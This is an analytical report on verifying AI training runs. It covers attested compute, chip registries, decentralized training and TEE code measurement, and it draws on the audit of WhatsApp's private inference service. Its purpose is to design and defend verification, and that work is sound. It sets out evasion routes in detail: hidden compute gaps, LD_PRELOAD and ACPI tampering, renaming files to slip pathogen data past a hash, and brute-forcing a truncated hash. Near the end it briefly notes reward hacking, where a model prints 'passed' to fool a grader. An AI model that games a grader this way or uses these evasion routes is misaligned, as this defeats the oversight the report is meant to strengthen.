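A bill is most useful as outside evidence of how many chips were available and for how long. Developers' own figures can be hard to reconcile even when there is no sign of cheating. *EngGPT2* gives about 2,000 GPU-hours for its long-context phase, but also says the phase lasted about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs, which could amount to 10,240 GPU-hours. Both statements may be true if most of the GPUs were busy only briefly, and a bill or a signed log could resolve the discrepancy.

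Bills and certificates can also differ for innocent reasons. A bill covers everything the customer rented, used or not, so if the developer in the example rents 52 spare servers, its bill comes to 24.2 million accelerator-hours, while the certificate lists 23.6 million. The bill does not show which model the chips trained or at what precision. The certificate can, but its accelerator-hours come from machines that the prover may control.

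Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as medium in effectiveness, which means that they provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade them. This rating is their judgement, not a test result. Such an actor could spread a job across several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the companies share information. Ansari similarly concludes that a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, showed that reporting by cloud companies was feasible, but that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer or cloud company were determined to cheat.

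## Showing that no unattested chips contributed

A certificate or a cloud bill can show how long the listed chips worked, but not that they did all the work. Part of the example model might come from an unattested chip, meaning a processor that has not given the verifier a valid attestation report for the period in question. The claim that only these chips contributed combines four claims, which the table lists from easiest to hardest to prove.

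| Claim | What the verifier has to rule out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No unattested chip joined the cluster's communications | An unlisted machine exchanging gradients with listed ones | Attestation between machines, encrypted links |
| The attested chips ran nothing else | A second job on the same hardware | Records covering the whole machine for all 60 days |
| No outside computation came in | Work done elsewhere that arrives as weights or data | A log of every input, with its origin |
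| No other cluster trained the model | A run on hardware the verifier has never seen | An account of every chip the developer could use |

### Keeping unlisted machines off the network

Attestation is most useful for the claim about communications. Two servers perform mutual attestation before they exchange gradients. Each proves to the other that it holds a key on the signed membership list, and they agree on a temporary key to encrypt the traffic. An unlisted machine connected to the network can't decrypt what it receives, and the listed servers discard whatever it sends.

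The list also saves work. If each of the 2,048 servers checked every other server's report, there would be about 4.2 million checks. With a signed list, the coordinating VM checks each server once, and the other servers only verify the VM's signature on the list.

The membership keys must never leave the confidential VMs, or an unlisted machine could use a copy to pass as a member. The encryption also has to cover every link that carries training traffic. Eight-GPU Hopper servers don't encrypt NVLink, so the keys protect traffic between servers but not between GPUs in the same server. Besides encryption, Baker and colleagues suggest occasional repeat challenges or tamper-evident cameras to confirm that a connection stays in place after the first check.

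A listed server also reads training data and checkpoints from storage. If one of those files contains gradients that another cluster computed, the server can load them and its membership key will still be valid. If a second cluster trains the same model without connecting to the first, the first cluster's logs will contain no record of it. So even a perfect membership list provides no evidence about other clusters.

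### Ruling out other work on the attested chips

An attestation report on one confidential VM does not cover the whole machine, because the hypervisor could start a second VM that the attested one cannot detect. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026, as a fellow at MIRI, that the second VM could run a different model or bypass all monitoring.

Gloria Z estimates how much a small gap could matter. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP/s, attested jobs appear to occupy every GPU, but 1 percent of the capacity goes to something else. The time needed to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement is

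$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days.}$$

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation rough. It assumes that the hidden work runs at the chips' peak speed. At the example run's 40 percent utilization, the work would take 289 days.

Over a year, those 10,000 GPUs could perform 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to account for about 68 percent of that capacity. For a run of 10^25 FLOP it has to account for 97 percent, and for 10^24, 99.7 percent. Ordinary faults can use up a margin that small. If each of the example run's 100 restarts left the cluster idle for ten minutes, the lost time would be 1.2 percent of the run.

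Some configurations can narrow the gap. In NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for B200 servers, one confidential VM holds all the GPUs. If that VM presents valid reports for all eight GPUs on the verifier's register, a second VM on the server has only leftover CPU time and memory, which are of little use for training a large model. The verifier still has to rule out other uses of the GPUs between restarts and other programs running inside the attested VM.

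A more thorough solution is to measure the hypervisor too, so that the verifier knows the machine either refuses to start other VMs or logs them. Baker and colleagues think a secure enough hypervisor is feasible. Some open-source hypervisors have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux, and a security expert they interviewed was confident that such a hypervisor would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. The hypervisor would also have to stay in control whenever the machine was on.

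The verifier can also test what is in a GPU's memory. Gloria Z describes a challenge in which the GPU must quickly compute something from data it should be holding, such as part of the declared weights. If the operator had swapped those weights out, the GPU could not respond in time. The challenge does not rule out a second model stored alongside the first. If each had as much memory as an H200, the 128 accelerators that share one copy of the example model would have 18 terabytes in total, of which the weights and optimizer state would take up 5.6. Gradients and activations need some of the remaining space, but not necessarily all of it.

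Baker and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which the verifier sends the cluster enough data to fill most of its memory and then asks for it back. This would leave no room for a hidden model or the declared one, so the natural time to run the test is during a restart. Even with such tests, proving that declarations are complete is among the problems that Gloria Z lists as having "no settled design", including for a data centre whose location and chips are known.

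### Computation that arrives as weights or data

Even if the attested chips ran only the declared job, other chips might have done much of the work beforehand. For example, if the starting weights are supposed to be random but come from a trained model, the finished model contains the results of a run that no certificate covers.

Baker and colleagues, drawing on work by Choi and others, propose making the starting weights verifiably random. One way to do this is with a coin-flip protocol, like the one Cankaya and colleagues suggest for encryption keys:

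1. The prover picks a secret random number and sends the verifier its hash.
2. The verifier replies with a random number of its own.
3. The prover reveals its number, and both sides combine the two into a seed.
4. The measured training software uses a published algorithm to expand the seed into 400 billion starting weights, and logs their hash.

The prover commits to its number before it learns the verifier's, so neither side controls the seed. The verifier can repeat the last step in a secure environment and compare the hashes, which takes almost no compute compared with training.

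Many legitimate runs start from an existing model. The prover then has to provide the certificate of the run that produced that model, the certificate of the run before that, and so on back to verifiably random weights. Models trained before certificates existed, including most models that developers can download today, have no certificate to provide. A verifier could accept a fixed list of such models and assign each one an estimated compute total, but an attested record would then rest partly on an unattested estimate.

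The results of computation done elsewhere can also enter the cluster as training data. The example run's 14 trillion tokens take up roughly 30 terabytes at about two bytes each. That is 37 times the size of the finished 800-gigabyte model, so capping the amount of incoming data could not exclude weights from elsewhere. Baker and colleagues warn of training code that copies precomputed values out of the "data" instead of calculating updates. To rule this out, the verifier needs a log of the inputs and a review of the code that reads them.

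A prover doesn't have to disguise distillation, because a larger model's outputs are ordinary training data. Synthetic data raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the earlier breakdown of the example developer's compute, generating private synthetic data took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining. If other chips generated that data, the claim that only the 16,384 accelerators contributed is false, even if every record from those accelerators is accurate. The prover could instead claim more narrowly that only the chips in the training certificate and in the certificates for the synthetic data contributed.

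The same rule should apply to every input model, including distillation teachers, synthetic data generators and reward models. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for large-scale inference, where any model in use would need a declared training history.

For the data itself, they propose tracing a random sample to its source. The prover could give a document's position in a large public dataset, ask an outside supplier to confirm that it provided the document, or produce the program that generated it. None of these is conclusive. Someone could have planted a message in the public dataset, and the supplier could be colluding with the prover. Requiring public datasets to be old would make planting impractically slow, but the developer would lose recent data, which might make its model worse.

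Tracing also can't remove all outside computation from ordinary web text. Web pages now include plenty of chatbot-written text, and usually nobody can identify which model wrote it, let alone produce that model's certificate. The parties would have to agree on an exception for public text, as the EU's counting guidelines do for publicly accessible synthetic data.

Finally, a developer can merge the model with another by averaging their weights. If it merges them during the run, the other model's weights have to enter the cluster as a file, and the log should contain that file's hash. If it merges them after the run, the merged model won't match the output hash in the certificate, but the verifier will notice only if it compares that hash with the hash of the model the developer actually uses. Converting the weights to a smaller number format also changes the hash, so this harmless step needs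 a certificate too.

### Accounting for every other chip

Comparing hashes does not help with a model the verifier never sees. The developer might own a second cluster and use it to train a secret model from scratch, or to continue training from the certified weights. To rule this out, the verifier has to show there was no spare hardware capable of either.

Compute accounting does this for known chips:

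$$\text{unexplained chip-hours} = \text{chips} \times \text{hours available} - \text{chip-hours explained by declared jobs}$$

At the example run's pace, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and 10^24 takes about 700,000. If the unexplained chip-hours across all the developer's clusters total less than the relevant figure, they were too few for a forbidden run at that pace. For safety, the verifier should assume that hidden work ran faster than the example run.

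The explanations have to be consistent across the whole set of machines. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a verifier knows only what each of two servers could have done. The first could have performed 100 FLOP of job A or 200 of job B, and the second could have performed 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. Each figure is possible, but if the first server actually ran B and the second ran A, they performed 200 of each, and half the work is missing from the record. The verifier can guard against this by rejecting any account where a different allocation of jobs would have produced more of both.

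None of this covers a chip that is missing from the list. Scher and Thiergart would look for chips rather than secret data centres, because covert sites are hard to find and several can be used together for one run. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. In Baker and colleagues' registry, a verifier would track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Owners of small numbers of chips might be exempt.

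The smaller the violation a verifier wants to catch, the more chips it must sample. Suppose a registry covers four million chips, about the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, according to one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. The verifier asks to see chips picked at random from the registry. If a prover has secretly moved 16,384 of them, about 560 requests give a 90 percent chance of asking for at least one. But at the example run's pace, 490 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, and the verifier would need about 18,800 requests for the same chance of detecting that they were missing. Sampling also finds only registered chips that have gone missing. Chips that never entered the registry have to be caught at the factory or, if already sold, traced afterwards.

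Existing export records are a poor substitute for a current count of the chips at a site. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US licence applications and export filings record how many chips an exporter shipped to a customer over time. Only one category of approved foreign data centres has to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Many chips also pass through distributors and a diffuse network of small resellers.

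Attestation could make a registry easier to check. In one method that Avellar and Grunewald rate highly, a server at a known location sends a challenge to a chip and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. The method does not work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart add that somebody who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

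Inspectors can also visit, but checking serial numbers isn't enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme involved replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and checking everyone's credentials. A signed challenge would help because a non-working replica can't answer one, but inspectors would also have to rule out a relay attack.

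Inspections of declared sites do not reveal undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images, records from data-centre suppliers and checks for hidden rooms during construction, but treat all of these as supplements because a determined state could get around them.

### Bandwidth limits and training over slow links

Another option is to leave chips where they are but prevent separate groups from training together. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting, for example, 128 chips with fast links while giving the group only a very slow connection to anything outside it. The group could still send answers to users, because text needs little bandwidth, but could not send gradients quickly enough to train efficiently with other groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The verifier would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to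 see any code.

If such a group generated 100,000 tokens per second, sending its answers would need about 1.6 megabits per second (Mb/s) of bandwidth. One full set of 16-bit gradients for the example model is 800 gigabytes and would take 46 days to send at that speed. Loading a new 800-gigabyte model would take as long, so the operator would need a supervised way to bring weights in.

How well the limit works depends on how much data training has to exchange, and that amount has fallen sharply. In March, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported what is probably the largest training run over the internet with published details. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant contributed at least eight B200 GPUs, and each round used updates from up to 20 participants.

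Each participant trained separately for 30 steps between exchanges. It then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to its weights, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This cut the data in each exchange by a factor of 146. The finished model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several standard tests, although that model dates from 2023 and the comparison did not control for differences in training data.

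Lidin and colleagues report that chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, with connections capped at 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with that compression each update is about 2 gigabytes and takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, while the reported average for all communication is 70 seconds per round. But even if each participant uploaded its own update and then downloaded everyone else's at the capped speeds, the chips would still have spent about 64 percent of the time computing.

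The table compares this run with two earlier ones that Lidin and colleagues list, and with a later one, Pluralis-8B. The last column is an estimate from model size and number of tokens.

| Run | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
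| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Each Covenant-72B participant needed enough memory for the whole model, so a verifier could hope to exclude large models by keeping groups of chips small. Pluralis-8B is a smaller model, but it weakens that hope because no machine had to hold all of it. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe dividing the model into seven stages, with each machine holding only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most of them with consumer GPUs on internet connections. *Agora* reports 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized run on H100s. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes another method that reduces the memory each machine needs, which was used to train a mixture-of-experts model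 of 2 billion parameters on 16 separate 48-gigabyte GPUs.

Slowing connections only some of the time may not help much either. In *SPICE* (2026), machines exchange fewer numbers with more partners, and training keeps much of its speed when links slow down temporarily.

A strict enough bandwidth limit could still work against these methods. With Covenant's compression, one update for the example model would be about 11 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 Mb/s would take 15 minutes, compared with 18 hours for uncompressed gradients, so a limit that once looked safe might now allow training. At 1.6 Mb/s, the compressed update would take 15 hours, leaving time for about 95 exchanges in 60 days, while Covenant-72B needed thousands. No one has tested whether a 400-billion-parameter model could train well with so few exchanges, or with that much compression.

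Such a strict limit suits chips used only for inference. It is harder to apply to the declared training cluster, which would need an average of 46 Mb/s just to receive its text over 60 days. A connection that fast could also carry a compressed update from outside about every half hour. Instead, the prover could load all the data before training, close the connection, and keep checkpoint storage inside the boundary.

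The runs in the table are still small by the standards of current law. Covenant-72B used about half of MIRI's proposed limit, a twentieth of the EU threshold and a seventieth of the compute in the example run. A public project that recruits strangers' computers would be a poor way to train a model in secret, but a state could use the same methods at its own scattered sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. They conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

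Large companies have their own reasons to spread training across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs across a company's own data centres from volunteer projects, and notes that a single large site had appealed to regulators because it was easy to detect. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says Microsoft, Google and others are building connected gigawatt-scale data centres that could share one enormous run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A certificate from one site in such a run would be accurate but omit most of the run's computation.

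Low-bandwidth training also makes it easier for a prover to combine compute hidden in several small gaps in the evidence. Baker and colleagues note that several small violations can add up to a large one, and suggest setting stricter thresholds for each part of a verification scheme than for the whole. If a verifier could miss 3 × 10^23 FLOP under each of the four claims, a prover might hide 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training in total, which is more than MIRI's limit.

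## What code measurements show about data and objective

A verifier that has accounted for every chip still has to find out what those chips were training a model to do. Attestation reports help, but the hashes in them can stay the same even if the training data or the behaviour that training rewards changes.

### What a launch hash covers

When a confidential VM starts on an AMD processor, the chip hashes the memory pages that hold the VM's starting image to produce the launch digest. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a working service that runs AI models on users' messages in confidential VMs so that Meta cannot read the messages. In this service, the digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line (its start-up settings) and the initrd, a small package of programs that the kernel runs first. The initrd contains the expected hash of the main file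 system and checks the file system against it, so the digest covers those files indirectly.

The VM loads everything else later, including application programs, model weights and prompts, which each have their own hash in Meta's system. Software inside the VM checks these hashes as it loads the files and adds them to the evidence it sends out. Without that step, the evidence would look the same whichever weights the VM loaded.

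In a training run, much of what shapes the model arrives after launch.

| Input | A change that could alter the model |
|---|---|
| Training files | Replace some of the text on the storage servers |
| Settings | Draw one batch in ten from another dataset |
| Environment variables | Point the program to a different folder or library |
| Data order | Move a chosen set of documents to the end of the run |
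| Reward model | Load weights that give high scores to different answers |
| Reinforcement-learning environment | Change the test that decides whether an attempt succeeded |

None of these changes affects the launch hash unless the measured image contains the input itself or a hash of it.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's service

Before launching WhatsApp's Private Processing service, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws. Six consultants with full access to the source code examined the service in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, including eight high-severity ones. Several of the 28 came from files that the VM used but the launch digest did not cover.

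One of the high-severity flaws involved environment variables, which are settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. The host computer gave each VM a disk image of configuration files, and one of those files set environment variables. An attacker with access to the host could do the following:

1. Put a malicious software library in the disk image, disguised as one of the data files that the VM expects to copy.
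2. Add a line to the configuration file that sets `LD_PRELOAD`, a variable that makes Linux load a chosen library before the normal ones.
3. Start the VM. The library runs with full privileges and replaces the main service with an altered copy.
4. Answer attestation requests as usual. The launch digest still matches, because every measured file is unchanged.

Another flaw was in the ACPI tables, which the host uses to describe a VM's hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs at startup. The auditors added a table for a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into the VM's memory, again without changing the digest.

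The VMs also loaded model weights from "pickle" files, a Python format that can run arbitrary commands when a program opens the file, so a file meant to hold only numbers could also hold code. The VMs that ran the language models did not check the GPUs' attestation.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were low or informational severity. Meta now rejects dangerous environment variables, and a new bootloader checks the ACPI tables. Trail of Bits draws the general rule that a TEE must either measure every piece of data it loads or treat that data as potentially hostile.

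The service answers queries and does not train models, but a training server would load the same kinds of files. An unmeasured library could replace the function that reads the training data or the one that hashes it for the log. At Meta, the auditors were mainly worried about a rogue employee, who would have to get past colleagues and internal controls. A developer that wants to deceive a regulator would be a stronger attacker because it controls the host, the configuration files and the staff.

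### Two runs with the same measurement

The final weights $W$ of a training run depend on the measured code $c$, the settings $s$, the data $D$ and the random numbers $r$, but the launch measurement $m$ depends only on the code:

$$W = T(c, s, D, r), \qquad m = H(c)$$

Here $T$ stands for the whole training process. Suppose the developer in the example fine-tunes its model on 100,000 sample conversations. In 1,000 of them, the user asks for help making a pathogen. In dataset A, the reply is a refusal in 990 of those conversations and gives instructions in the other 10. In dataset B, the numbers are reversed. The two dataset files have the same name and number of tokens.

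A much simplified model shows what training does with them. It chooses between two replies, and gives instructions with probability $p$. If $k$ of the $n$ sample replies give instructions, the usual training loss is

$$L(p) = -\frac{k}{n}\log p - \frac{n-k}{n}\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = k/n$. A model trained on dataset A therefore gives instructions 1 percent of the time, and one trained on dataset B gives them 99 percent of the time. A real language model also retains behavior from pretraining, so it would not match these figures exactly, but the two datasets would still push it in opposite directions.

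Both runs start from the same VM image and execute the same program, so their launch measurements are identical. Their chip-hours and FLOP also match, because the program does the same arithmetic on the same number of tokens. In the workload certificate described earlier, only the hashes that depend on the data or the weights would differ.

The verifier can ask for progressively stronger evidence. The table shows what each kind adds and whether it would be enough to tell run A from run B.

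| Evidence | What it establishes | Does it separate run A from run B? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch hash | The VM started from a known image | No |
| Hash that includes settings and libraries | The program had known options and supporting code | No |
| Measurement during the run | The known program was present when the software measured it | No |
| Commitment to every piece of data | The prover fixed its data before training | It shows that the datasets differ, but not how |
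| Check of the data inside a TEE | The committed data passed or failed a known test | Yes, if the test is accurate |
| Attested link from data to weights | This model came from that data | Yes, and it shows which model came from which run |

### Settings, libraries and the running program

Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, brings settings into the launch measurement. Tinfoil commits to a configuration file in the kernel's command line, which the measurement covers. A small program in the initrd runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report.

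A training cluster could do the same for the learning rate, the batch size, the random seed and the version of every library. GPU code needs extra care because some frameworks compile parts of it while the program is running. Meta's list of logged files includes a cache of such compiled code. But a configuration file usually contains the location of the training data, and a hash of the location can't be used to check the contents. Runs A and B could have identical configuration files.

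Software can also change after launch. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who compromises the kernel of a running VM could modify programs, swap libraries or alter settings. A new attestation report requested on day 30 would not reveal this, because it would contain the verifier's new nonce but its launch digest would still describe the VM as it was launched on day one.

To learn about day 30, the verifier needs something inside the VM to take a new measurement. Schambach and colleagues built a kernel module that can do this by hashing the running machine-learning program and signing the result. The module is part of the measured kernel, so the verifier knows what took the measurement, but an attacker who took over the kernel could tamper with the module too. Most training programs consist of Python scripts, which a separate program called an interpreter runs. If the module hashes only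 the interpreter, the result will be the same for every script.

### Committing to the data

The simplest commitment is a list of hashes. The example run's text is about 30 terabytes. If the developer divides it into one-gigabyte shards (files) and hashes each one, the list of 30,000 hashes is just under a megabyte. The developer can send the list to the verifier before training starts.

The training software then has to confirm that it is reading the same data. If a dataset fits in the VM's protected memory, the software can load it, hash it once and train from that copy, which the operator cannot change. Larger datasets have to stay on outside storage, where the operator could replace a record at any time. Training programs usually read records in random order, so the software cannot hash each file from beginning to end as it trains.

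Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, solve this with a multiset hash, which gives the same result whatever order the records come in. In simplified form, it adds up the hashes of all the records:

$$M(D) = \sum_{d \in D} H(d) \bmod q$$

Here $q$ is a very large number. Each time the program reads a record, it hashes the record and adds the result to a running total. After one pass through the data, the total should equal the value the prover committed to. If the operator has replaced, removed or repeated a record, the two will differ. Real multiset hashes need a more careful construction to stop an attacker from finding a different set of records with the same total.

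The method might also work on a cluster. In the example run, each of the 128 copies of the model reads a different part of every batch. Each copy could keep its own total, and the coordinating VM could add the 128 totals. The total does not show the order in which records were read, and that order affects the final weights. The verifier would therefore also need the random seed and a measurement of the code that uses it to choose the next record.

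Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype with Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100. It slowed common operations by less than 11 percent compared with ordinary confidential computing. They also used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to confirm that the attestation protocol is secure under their assumptions, which exclude side channels and physical attacks such as swapping the GPU. The result is therefore less reassuring when the prover owns the machine.

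A commitment can also fail because the hash leaves something out. WhatsApp's service hashed each file in a folder, put the hashes in alphabetical order of filename, and hashed the resulting list, which did not include the filenames. Hess and colleagues showed that someone could rename the files without changing their order and get the same hash for a folder that the software would interpret differently.

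The same mistake would be serious in a training run. Suppose the developer commits to a folder with two files. `blocked.txt` contains documents about pathogens, and the software removes any copies of them from the training text in `corpus.txt`. After the verifier approves the folder, the developer renames `corpus.txt` to `spare.txt` and `blocked.txt` to `corpus.txt`. The file of pathogen documents still comes first in alphabetical order, so the hash is unchanged, but the software now trains on those documents.

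The auditors recommended packing each folder into a single file that preserves the names, then hashing that file. Their executive summary lists this flaw among those Meta resolved, but the detailed entry marks it as unresolved. In that entry, Meta replied that it was still considering longer-term fixes.

Even with a well-designed hash, the developer could commit to dataset B as easily as to dataset A.

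### Testing the data without seeing it

A verifier usually cares about some property of the data, such as whether it includes pathogen instructions or how much of it is licensed. Property attestation can prove that such a property holds without revealing the data.

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023), the prover has to show that the share of training records with a certain attribute equals a required value, which both sides know. The paper's example is the share of women in a dataset. The verifier has its own dataset, drawn from the same distribution as the prover's, and uses one part to build the attestation mechanism and the other to evaluate it. A regulator could perhaps obtain such a dataset for census records, but it is unlikely to have one comparable to a frontier developer's 14 trillion tokens.

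A program in a TEE can read the prover's data directly and release only the answer. *Laminator* (2024) uses Intel's SGX to produce "property cards", which are signed statements about a dataset or model, and bundles them with the certificates needed to check them. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider TEEs more practical than either zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that reveal only that a statement is true) or techniques that infer facts about training data from the finished model. But *Laminator* must run all its computation inside one SGX enclave, which is too slow for large language models. *PAL\*M* extends the approach to confidential VMs with GPUs.

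The check is more useful for some rules than for others. Suppose the example run's text consists of 14 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a program in a TEE picks 30,000 at random and finds none about making pathogens. The verifier can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than one document in 10,000 is about making pathogens. This would be good evidence for a rule that limits the proportion of such documents, but not for a rule that bans them, because as many as 1.4 million could remain.

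The program would have to read the whole dataset to enforce a ban. A classifier with one billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would take 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or only 0.08 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

Making a program accurate is harder than proving that it ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. They simulated 210 attempts to tamper with the filter's code, the attestation or the answer, and the verification procedure detected all of them. But on a set of chatbot conversations, the filter itself, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms.

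Those figures are for conversations, and a classifier built for training documents might do better, but a TEE can prove only that the classifier ran, so the classifier's errors carry over into the result. A developer with a copy of the classifier could also reword forbidden documents until they passed. The verifier could prevent this by keeping the classifier secret, but the developer would have to let an unknown program read its data and would want strict limits on what that program could send out.

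### Linking the data to the final weights

A check on dataset A is useless if the developer then trains on dataset B. The verifier needs one signed statement that covers the data, the training program and the finished model. *PAL\*M* produces such statements for individual operations, including pretraining and fine-tuning:

1. Somebody who wants the evidence, called the initiator, sends the machine a description of the operation, the inputs and a challenge.
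2. The confidential VM fetches the inputs and hashes them as it reads them.
3. It runs the operation on the CPU and GPU, hashes the outputs and obtains the GPU's attestation.
4. It puts these measurements into the CPU's attestation report, which also contains the launch measurement.
5. The initiator gives the signed report to any verifier that asks. The verifier checks it using information from Intel and NVIDIA.

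For fine-tuning, the report might include a single hash of the following values:

$$H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, H(s) \,\|\, M(D) \,\|\, H(W_0) \,\|\, H(W))$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting weights. The launch measurement in the same report identifies the code. If the verifier has already accepted a property check on a dataset with the value $M(D)$, it now knows that the check applies to this model.

The hash has to cover every input, including the secret ones. Jin and colleagues hash only the user's request and the agent's answer, leaving out the developer's private agent. This is enough for them because they want to prove only that the filter ran. In a training certificate, the same omission would let the prover change its private data without changing the hash.

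How much a signed link proves also depends on what the program does with the data it reads. A training program could hash every record in dataset A and add it to the total, then give most of those records a weight of zero in the loss. The report would correctly identify the program and the records, even though the records had almost no effect on the model. Proof-of-training-data tests, which rerun parts of a recorded run, could expose this, but without them someone has to read the program.

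### From a hash to code that someone has read

A measurement is a hash that looks like a random string of digits and letters, and nobody can work out from it what the software does. To interpret it, someone the verifier trusts has to read the source code, compile it, and confirm that the result has the same hash.

Compiling the same source code often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date or uses a newer version of a library. A reproducible build avoids this by fixing every input and listing each tool and library by its hash, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets an identical file. Gloria Z says reproducible builds are not yet normal practice. A common alternative is to have a service such as GitHub Actions compile the code and sign a statement that the program came from that source, but the verifier then has to trust the service.

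The WhatsApp audit shows what can go wrong without either. Meta's engineers compiled one of the bootloaders by hand and stored it where the deployment system could fetch it. The bootloader was supposed to compare all 32 bytes of the kernel's hash with the expected value. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have written a version that compared only the first four bytes and slipped it into a routine update. That version would have behaved normally in every test, and Meta would have approved and published its measurement.

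The engineer would then need a malicious start-up file whose hash began with the right four bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so at ten million attempts per second the search would take around seven minutes. The attestation would be valid and would contain a measurement that Meta had approved.

Meta has since introduced automated builds with a record of where each program came from, and says it is working toward reproducible builds. The auditors classed the problem as partially resolved. They also recommended requiring two engineers on independent teams to approve each new measurement before publication.

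A developer's training code is usually secret. One option is for the verifier's auditors to read the source on the developer's premises, compile it on a computer that both sides have inspected, and leave with only the hash. The verifier would then accept the hash on the auditors' word. The auditors would act as what Chantasantitam and colleagues call a "trusted authority", which supplies the reference values that correspond to a property. Meta has used a similar arrangement, showing some of its private files to security reviewers under confidentiality agreements.

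A TEE could also compile the code. A public build program would receive the encrypted source, compile it with a known compiler, and sign a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the compiled code. The source could then stay secret from everyone except its reviewers.

A developer could also keep the secret part small. In Jin and colleagues' design, the private agent runs inside an open-source program that controls all its inputs and outputs. A training system might similarly use open-source code to read the data, hash it and save checkpoints, and let the developer add a secret model design and optimizer. The secret part could interfere with the public part, however. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private agent to text files that cannot run as code. Secret training code has to run, so the public part would have to isolate it instead.

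Gloria Z leaves open whether any such arrangement can work for frontier models. Hiding the secret parts does little harm if they are only numbers that public code multiplies together. But real systems are more complicated, and reviewers who can see only some of the code may be unable to tell what the hidden code makes the visible code do.

Reviews also have to keep up with updates. Meta releases a new base image for its VMs about once a week. At that rate, the example run would go through eight or nine images in 60 days, and auditors would have to examine the changes in each. Meta records every approved image in an append-only log that Cloudflare maintains, so that researchers can inspect old images as well as new ones. If someone found a hidden flaw in an image six months after a training run ended, the verifier could use such a log to work out which parts of the run had used that image.

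### Evidence about the training objective

An auditor who can read the code can find the loss function, which is often only a few lines long. In pretraining, it rewards the model for predicting the next token, so nearly everything specific about what the model learns comes from the text. In later stages, even which way training pushes the model can depend on data.

For example, developers often train a reward model on human preferences. Each record contains a prompt $x$ and two answers, and a label showing which one a person preferred. If $y_1$ is the preferred answer and $y_2$ is the other, a standard loss function for the reward model $R$ is

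$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. Minimizing the loss trains $R$ to give preferred answers higher scores. If someone swaps every label, the same code trains $R$ to give preferred answers lower scores. A model trained to score highly under this $R$ would learn to produce the answers that people disliked. The prompts, answers and loss function would be unchanged, so a commitment has to cover the labels as well as the text to reveal the swap.

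Reinforcement learning makes this problem harder. The training code increases the model's average score, but the score comes from a grader, which may be another model, a set of tests or a human. Suppose the task is to write a program, and the grader accepts any program that prints "passed". The model may learn to print "passed" instead of doing the task. An auditor reading the training code would see only an instruction to maximize the score.

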